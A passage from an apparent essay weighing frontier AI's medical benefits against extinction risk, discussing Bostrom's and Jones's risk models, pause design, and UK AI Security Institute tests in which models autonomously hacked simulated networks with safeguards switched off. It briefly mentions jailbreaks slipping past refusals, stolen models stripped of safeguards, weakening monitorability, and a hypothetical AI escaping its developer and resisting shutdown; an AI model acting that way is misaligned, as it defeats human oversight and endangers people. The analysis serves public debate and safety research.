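Their favourite example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. By 2022 it had predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, which anyone can look up for free, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of molecules, so it can't write malware or deceive anyone. A narrow system like this can't seize power for itself, but people can still use one to do harm. Urbina and colleagues (2022) set a drug-design program to look for toxic molecules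 instead of avoiding them, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 that it predicted would be toxic, including the nerve agent VX.

The drugs in the table and the Swedish cancer screening also came from specialised methods, not from frontier chatbots. Even OpenAI has used a specialised model for biology. Its *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes training a small protein model, GPT-4b micro, which redesigned proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. OpenAI started from a scaled-down version of a general model, however, so the boundary between specialised and general systems isn't always clear.

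General models have since outperformed specialised programs on some computer tests. On a test of how drug-like molecules fit into proteins, oaoage reports that GPT-6.2 scored 93 per cent and DiffDock-L, a specialised program, scored 50 per cent. On another test, which required building a new protein around a fixed structure, OpenAI's strongest internal model succeeded 43.7 per cent of the time, against 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion, a leading specialised system. However, some of the test problems may have appeared in the models' training data, and OpenAI warned in its account of GPT-4b micro that scores on computer tests may not carry over to the real world.

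Laboratory results are better evidence, and they show specialised models still ahead. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 had a success rate of 10.9 per cent for designing binders, while RFdiffusion's original paper reported 19 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two teams used partly different targets. But Pacesa and colleagues (2025) reported an average of 46 per cent for BindCraft, a newer specialised system. GPT-6.2 also relied on specialised models to supply the amino acid sequences for its designs and to choose which ones to test.

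General models are more useful where nobody has built a specialised tool. AlphaFold needed decades of measured protein structures to learn from, and most scientific questions have no such archive. A general model can read the literature, form a hypothesis, write a program to test it and run AlphaFold when it needs a protein's shape. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reports that GPT-5 had done such work in laboratory biology. According to OpenAI, the model made a standard method of copying DNA 79 times as efficient.

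Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI with this breadth but without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would develop theories about the world and answer questions with an estimate of its uncertainty, but would not act. A medical researcher could ask it which of 50 proteins is most likely to drive a disease, then run the experiment. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to build such a system.

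The main difficulty is that much of the speed comes from letting AI act. Anthropic's 950 agents finished their search in 21 hours because they didn't wait for a person to approve every step. People could also easily turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. Nobody has yet shown that a Scientist AI can match frontier models. The proposal is therefore a reason to fund research on safer designs, but not yet proof that people could have the same benefits without the risk.

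A simpler way to improve diagnosis is to make better use of existing models. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on Microsoft's system, reports that OpenAI's o3 model on its own diagnosed 78.6 per cent of cases correctly, at an estimated $7,850 per case in tests and consultations. With Microsoft's system organising the work, o3 diagnosed 79.9 per cent correctly at $2,397 per case. Hospitals could still use o3 if a state stopped developers from building more capable models, so most of the benefit would remain.

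The mathematical results are different. OpenAI's proofs came from an unreleased model, and the models of 2025 had solved very few famous problems. General models found the proofs first, by a wide margin, though a more specialised prover might eventually have found them too. Such a prover would be comparatively safe, since it could work without internet access and a computer could check its answers.

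Amodei's forecast depends most on frontier systems, because it assumes AI that is better at research than any that exists today. Narrow tools might deliver some of the same cures over several decades instead of one. How many people would die during the delay depends on how much faster frontier AI would be. The drug trials under way can't settle that, because none is testing a drug that a frontier model designed.

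## Weighing AI's benefits against catastrophic risk

Nick Bostrom and the Stanford economist Charles Jones have each modeled how much risk a given number of saved lives could justify, which one can work out without knowing how many lives frontier AI would save. Both find that the tolerable risk is surprisingly high if AI would help people live much longer. Jones also finds that the tolerable risk is low if AI would only make people richer.

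### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, to playing Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead compares it to heart bypass surgery. A patient with severe heart disease might live several more months without the operation. They could die during surgery, but if it works, they gain many years in better health. Unlike someone who chooses to play Russian roulette, the patient was already dying. Bostrom thinks humanity is in the patient's position, because everyone alive today will die within decades unless we find a way to stop ageing.

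His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, everybody's yearly chance of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, and stays there. People would then live for about 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

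(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. Eliminating cancer would add about three years, which by the same reasoning would justify a 7 per cent chance of killing everyone (1 − 40/43). Hardly anyone would accept that trade, so the model must omit something people care about.

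The life-expectancy model leaves out aversion to risk. Someone who cared only about life expectancy would be indifferent to a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom grants that few people would take that bet, even with $10,000 added. His later models therefore give less weight to years added to an already long life, and some also discount years far in the future. Discounting alone, at his medium rate of 3 per cent a year, lowers the 97 per cent cut-off to about 44 per cent, because most of the 1,400 years are too distant to count for much.

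### How long to wait

A heart patient may put off an operation in the hope of a safer method. Bostrom's timing model allows for this by assuming that safety research reduces the risk of a launch by a constant fraction each year. The risk after *t* years is then *P*(*t*) = *p*₀ × exp(−*kt*), where *p*₀ is the risk of launching today and *k* is the rate of safety progress. People die at a yearly rate of *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. Life expectancy for a launch at time *t* is

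*E*(*t*) = [1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*)] / *m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × [1 − *P*(*t*)] / *m*₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the share of people who survive until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years they would gain. Life expectancy is highest when

*t* = (1/*k*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *k*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. The table applies the formula to nine cases. A risk of 20 per cent that "falls by 10% a year" is 18 per cent after one year.

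| Risk of extinction today | Falls by 1% a year | Falls by 10% a year | Falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |

The delays are mostly short because, in the model, one person in 40 dies each year and misses the chance of a 1,400-year life. If safety research is fast, it soon removes most of the risk, and further waiting gains little. If it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths. A 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year drops by only half a percentage point in the first year, so launching at once is optimal in the model, even with a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies.

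But the model greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At its rate of one death per 40 people each year, about 205 million people would die annually. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.76 per cent of the world's population. The model's rate is too high because Bostrom gives everyone the same yearly chance of death, while most people die old and most people alive today are not old. With the actual death rate in the formula, the best delay for a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year rises from 8 months to about 11 years. It would be somewhat shorter in practice, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

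Bostrom's more elaborate models also support a pause, but a late one. Once developers have a system that can do everything people can, safety researchers can test it directly instead of working on weaker systems, and can use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom therefore expects a "safety windfall" in the first months. He suggests developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, the developer tests the system repeatedly, launching it if it keeps passing and waiting if it fails. He warns that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

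This plan assumes that researchers can safely study a finished superintelligence before its release. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models for the UK AI Security Institute and found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than expected. A developer who rushed to build the most capable system possible might therefore find it too hard to monitor by the time they paused to study it.

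Bostrom notes that his models include only the interests of people alive today and assume that one person could choose the launch date, although no one has that much control. He states that the analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

### Jones on wealth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers how much risk people would accept to become richer. He imagines an AI that raises annual growth in consumption per person from 2 per cent to 10 per cent, which would double living standards about every seven years. Using it carries a one-time, immediate risk of killing everyone.

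How large a risk of extinction is worth taking depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of one more dollar. If γ is 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter, and if γ is 3, to an eighth. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for each benefit, according to Jones's model.

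| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because wellbeing has an upper limit and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones illustrates the diminishing value of extra consumption by remarking that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year, so they have a lot to lose.

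Longer lives don't lose their value in the same way. If AI cut the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, life expectancy in the model would rise from 100 years to 200. Jones points out that this benefit is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. People can die of cancer or because of AI, and they care about their total chance of dying.

The first row of the table, where γ is exactly 1, is the least believable. It implies that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking in return for unlimited consumption, which Jones himself finds unappealing. A γ of 2 or 3 better matches how people treat risks to their lives. At those values, the median estimate of 5 per cent from the 2023 survey of AI researchers is slightly too high to accept for growth alone, but far below the cut-off if AI would also halve death rates. The case for taking the risk therefore depends almost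 entirely on the medical benefits, the largest of which are still forecasts.

The models can also be extremely sensitive to small changes in the risk. In a simpler version with γ equal to 1, society gets richer but runs more total risk the longer it uses the AI. If each year of use carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction, the best choice is to continue for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a total risk of 1 in 3. If the yearly chance is 2 per cent, which nobody can currently distinguish from 1 per cent, the best choice is never to start.

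Jones lists some reasons to be more cautious than his cut-offs suggest. His model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, though many people think the chance of extinction is worse. It also leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has reduced the risk.

In 2025, Jones estimated how much safety research would be worth. If a life is worth $10 million, each person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's output per head in the United States, to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death. Spread over 20 years, that comes to about 5 per cent of national income a year. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8 per cent of national income. In a third of the simulations, the best level was zero, because the risk was too small or the research too ineffective.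 These figures give no weight to future generations. Funding safety research restricts nobody's conduct, apart from the taxes needed to pay for it, so a liberal state could do it on weaker evidence than it would need for a delay.

### What a year's delay would cost

One can estimate the value of a delay without assuming 1,400-year lives or choosing a value for γ. Suppose a successful AI would prevent a fraction *f* of the world's 62 million deaths a year, and a year's delay would lower the chance of everyone dying by *d*. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the delay saves more lives than it costs when

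*d* × 8.2 billion > *f* × 62 million

If AI would have prevented every death that year, the delay must cut the chance of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points, for example from 5 per cent to 4.24 per cent. If AI would have prevented a tenth of the deaths, a cut of 0.08 points is enough. Even a tenth is an ambitious assumption, because it would mean saving 6.2 million lives a year, roughly ten times the number lost to malaria.

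Whether a year of safety research could achieve such a cut depends partly on the size of the original risk. The next table gives the share of that risk that the delay would have to remove.

| Chance of extinction without delay | AI would prevent all deaths | AI would prevent a tenth | AI would prevent a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% of the risk | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 0.38% | More than all of it | 20% | 2% |
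| 0.05% | More than all of it | More than all of it | 15% |

The first row uses the AI researchers' median, though their question also covered permanent disempowerment. The second uses the superforecasters' median from 2022, and the third assumes that the researchers overestimated the risk a hundredfold. Two people who agree about the value of a life could still disagree about whether to delay AI by a year. Someone who believes the lowest figure, and expects AI to prevent a tenth of all deaths, can consistently oppose the delay even if it would make AI perfectly safe. Someone who believes the highest figure should support the delay even if it would remove only a sixty-sixth of the risk.

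Other assumptions matter too:

- **A smaller catastrophe.** If the feared event would kill a tenth of humanity, the delay has to lower its probability by ten times as much, or 0.76 points when AI would have prevented a tenth of deaths.
- **Years of life.** If a typical patient would gain 10 years from AI's cures and a typical victim of the catastrophe would lose 40, each patient's death counts for a quarter as much. The required cut falls from 0.08 points to 0.02. If AI would stop ageing altogether, the patients would also lose centuries by dying too early, so this adjustment would no longer apply.
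- **Other dangers.** Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year of an engineered pandemic that kills everyone, and a successful AI would prevent it. The delay then has to cut the risk from AI by a further 0.1 points, which is more than the deaths from disease required.
- **Longer delays.** Ten years of delay cost about ten times as many lives as one, but safety researchers will probably solve the easier problems first. The tenth year is therefore harder to justify than the first.

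The calculation counts a death from AI and a death from untreated disease as equally bad. Many liberals would require a larger benefit before letting a company endanger people who haven't agreed to the risk. On that view, the delay is easier to justify than these figures suggest.

### The liberal case for speed

When a state delays AI, it forcibly stops people from building something that might save strangers' lives. Nobody can compensate a patient who dies of cancer during the delay. Under Feinberg's presumption in favour of liberty, the state has to show that the delay would make AI safer. This seems to me the best argument against slowing AI, because it rests on the same concern for life as the argument for caution.

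Bostrom adds that delay is hardest on people who are badly off. A healthy 25-year-old can wait ten years for a safer system, but an 80-year-old with heart failure can't. People who are poor or in constant pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. He argues that if governments should give priority to the worst-off, they should favor launching earlier than a simple count of life-years would support.

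A delay also might not make anyone safer. If *d* is zero, every death that AI would have prevented is a pure loss. Bostrom describes many ways this could happen. Developers might move to a country whose government has fewer scruples, or armies might continue the work in secret. Computer chips could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly and dangerously when it ends. A temporary ban could become permanent, and enforcing it worldwide could require a degree of surveillance that liberals would normally oppose.

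He thinks the least dangerous pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead over rivals to take extra precautions. This needs no new police powers, and it ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that any such lead is currently a few months, which may be too short. A pause agreed between the United States and China could last longer, and inspectors could check that the largest computing centres were idle.

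These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, and anyone proposing one should be able to explain what researchers would do with the time. They don't show that every pause would fail. Several of the dangers also exist if development continues quickly, since armies are interested in powerful AI whether or not civilian companies slow down.

### Objections from preferences and future generations

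Some opponents of speed reply that a delay only postpones AI's benefits, while extinction would destroy them for ever. Most people alive today would indeed receive the same cures a year later, but others would die before the cures arrived. Even if AI's medical benefits took ten years to build up, a one-year delay would eventually mean losing as many people as the full benefits would save in a year, with the deaths spread over the decade. The calculation already accounts for the difference between postponing the benefits and destroying them, because it compares one year's deaths with the lives of all 8.2 billion people.

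Häggström, who wants a solid majority of the world to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, objects that Bostrom's models ignore what people want. He thinks the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a 1,000-year life, and would find the question crazy. Defenders of the models could reply that people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström rightly calls that paternalism. Feinberg let climbers decide for themselves what Everest is worth, and people who would rather have an ordinary lifespan than gamble for a very long one deserve the same respect.

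People also care about others, but Bostrom thinks this makes little difference overall. An old woman may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for her sake. In an online discussion of his paper, critics answered that many people also want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died, and that no similar wish favours an earlier launch. Bostrom replied that voters and governments spend little on the distant future, and not much on people now living in other countries.

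He has a point about budgets, but even a modest concern for later generations changes his results. Suppose a launch today carries a 50 per cent risk of extinction, and that risk falls by 5 per cent a year. Under his formula, the best time to launch is in about 9 years, when the risk is 32 per cent. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations, they could wait about 22 years, until the risk is 16 per cent.

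Counting future generations in full usually strengthens the case for caution. In 2003 Bostrom himself argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Jones found an exception when he gave more weight to the future and assumed that AI would halve death rates. The acceptable risk of extinction rose to about 90 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. But his model compares only using AI now with never using it. If people could have the same cures 20 years later at a lower risk, almost every future generation would still benefit, so accepting a 90 per cent chance of losing all those generations would be absurd.

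Häggström also accuses Bostrom of giving himself a "deniability clause", since by saying that he is considering only people alive today, Bostrom can disown the conclusion if anyone calls it reckless. Bostrom replied to similar complaints in the online discussion that he wouldn't argue that this perspective is the correct one, but that it might form part of a more plausible view and was worth working out separately. He asked whether his critics would also condemn the earlier papers he had written entirely from the perspective of future generations. That is a fair defence of the models, but it works less well for "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which he offers as a possible practical lesson even though he has left out half of the considerations.

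Another critic pointed out that the simple model treats a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years of life. Almost everyone would call the second a monstrous crime. Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. That distinction might excuse a government that failed to stop a launch, but it doesn't excuse the developer who launches the system.

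The surgery comparison also assumes that there is no other treatment. If narrower tools or ordinary research could slow ageing, patients could wait for a safer operation. Bostrom accepts this, and calculates that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than 10 years would now. In the discussion he said that progress on longevity had been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. This is a reason to fund longevity research whatever one thinks of a pause, because it would save lives and reduce the harm done by waiting.

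### Has AI reached a clear and present danger?

An AI that could halve the world's death rate would surely count as extremely valuable, so its developers could claim that Feinberg's view permits them to run risks up to the point of "clear and present danger". Two reports that the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2026 help show how close the technology is to that limit.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's models on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026),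 GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

People who favour speed can point out that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9 adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The public version is also harder to misuse. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On this view, the danger would be clear and present if the public model, with its safeguards on, were breaking into well-defended hospitals or power grids, or if someone were about to use it that way. A clear and present danger of losing control would require something like a system that had escaped its developer and was resisting attempts to shut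 it down.

Those who favour caution would set the ceiling lower. The same figures mean that 8.5 per cent of the forbidden requests got through, and a criminal can try more than once. A thief who stole the model could also try to remove its safeguards. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a further reason to worry that the harms will arrive before the benefits. Large economic gains require AI to take over nearly all the steps in a process, since the steps that still need people hold up the rest, but doing damage may require AI to take over only one. An AI that is superb at software but can't run a clinical trial won't cure cancer, yet it could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. On the cautious view, the danger is already present before a model's release, because that is the last good chance to prevent harm from a model that anyone could copy.

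For cyberattacks, the cautious side has the better argument about releasing a model this capable without safeguards. The danger would be clear from the institute's test and present as soon as criminals could download the model. With safeguards, the evidence supports strict security and independent testing, but it doesn't yet show that the public model is too dangerous to use.

The test doesn't, however, show a clear danger of extinction, because breaking into a simulated network is much easier than defeating every human attempt to regain control. Combining the test's success rate with the death toll of human extinction would repeat the Supreme Court's mistake in *Dennis*. But waiting for a clear danger is safe only if people can see it in time. Taylor and colleagues found that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, so a developer could miss the last good chance to stop one without knowing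 that it had become dangerous.
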